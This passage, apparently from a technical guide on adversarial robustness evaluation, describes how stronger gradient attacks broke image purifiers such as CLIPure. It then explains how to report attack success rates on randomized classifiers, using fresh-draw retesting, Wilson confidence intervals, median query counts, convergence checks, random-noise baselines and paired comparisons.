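Incorrect gradients also remain a problem for newer purifiers. *TARO* re-examined CLIPure, which cleans an image by running an optimisation at test time. The earlier attack ignored part of how this optimisation depends on the input. Including the missing part reduced the accuracy of CLIPure's two versions from 91.1% and 88.0% to zero.

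Memory and computing time are still obstacles. *NADD* (2026) uses 20 draws per step but notes that a purifier can need several hundred denoising steps, which makes full gradients very demanding to compute. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* solves the memory part of the problem by computing exact gradients with memory use that does not grow with the number of steps.

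Gradient-free attacks played little part in this history. Square Attack is part of standard AutoAttack, so it may have contributed to Nie and colleagues' original figure. The large corrections all came from better gradients, more draws or a better-suited gradient attack. PixelDefend, an older kind of purifier, is the exception, because SPSA exposed its weakness without using the model's gradients.

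### Reporting the result

Suppose an evaluator attacks 100 images that a randomized classifier normally labels correctly, at ε = 8/255. The search may use 10,000 evaluations per image, enough for 312 candidates with 32 repeats each. It ends with a wrong label on 90 images. Before reporting a success rate, the evaluator sends each final perturbation to the classifier 50 more times, with draws that the search did not use:

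| Number of images | Fooling probability on fresh draws |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.05 |

The average fooling probability is 70%, so submitting each image once more would produce about 70 successes per 100 images. Counting an image as fooled when most of its submissions are misclassified would give a success rate of 80% in the long run, while requiring three wrong answers in a row would give about 56%. The report therefore has to state its criterion. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* retested its perturbations on 32 fresh draws, and the accuracies of three purifiers stayed within 2.6 percentage points of the original scores.

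The success rate also needs a confidence interval. For a share p̂ of n images, the 95% Wilson interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If 70 of 100 images succeed when each is submitted once, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 60% to 78%. With 400 images and the same success rate, the interval would be about half as wide. A search that never succeeds also needs an interval, because after no successes in 100 images, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate is 3%.

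With all 50 draws for each of the 100 images, the evaluator should calculate one fooling probability per image and base the margin of error on the spread between images. The standard deviation here is about 0.35, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.35/√100, or about 7 points, and the interval is 63% to 77%. Treating the 5,000 results as independent tests would give a margin of only 1.3 points, which is too small because the sample still contains just 100 images. Once each image has enough draws, adding images narrows the margin more than adding draws.

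A published "±" may measure only the variation between runs, not the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of images. Lee and Kim report 46.84 ± 1.44%, where 1.44 is the standard deviation over five runs on the same 512 images. The uncertainty from having only 512 images is about 4.3 points in either direction.

Median query counts should include failed attacks. Suppose an attack is run on 100 images with a limit of 10,000 evaluations per image, and 80 images meet the majority criterion, 40 of them within 2,000 evaluations and 50 within 3,500. The median is about 2,000 for the successful attacks but about 3,500 for all 100 images, with each failure counted as more than 10,000. If fewer than half of the attacks succeed, the overall median can only be reported as above 10,000. Lee and Kim's PGD attack used 200 steps with 20 draws per step, or 4,000 gradient computations per image.

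A single success rate can't show whether the search had finished. The evaluator should save the best perturbation at several budgets and test each on fresh draws, alongside random noise:

| Evaluations per image | Search | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 8% |
| 3,000 | 55% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 10% |

The search gained 15 points in the last stage, so a larger budget would probably raise its success rate further. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* checked this by running its attack for longer on 20 pages. Accuracy fell by another 2.5 points for one purifier, so that attack had nearly converged. For another purifier it fell by another 15 points, with a confidence interval of 2.5 to 30 points, so that attack clearly had not converged.

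A fair baseline applies the search's selection rule to random noise too. Here the evaluator would generate 312 random patterns per image, score each 32 times, keep the best and retest it on fresh draws of the defence's randomness. The report should also give the error rate on clean images. If the classifier mislabels clean images on 7% of draws, most of the 10% measured with random noise would occur without it.

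The evaluator should then repeat the comparison at several values of ε. The distance between the search's curve and the noise curve shows how much the search contributes. If both curves are near 100%, the result gives little information about the quality of the search.

Two attacks tested on the same images should be evaluated with a paired comparison. If, in a sample of 100 images, attack A succeeds on 12 where attack B fails, and B succeeds on 4 where A fails, then A leads by 8 percentage points. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the lead could easily be due to chance.
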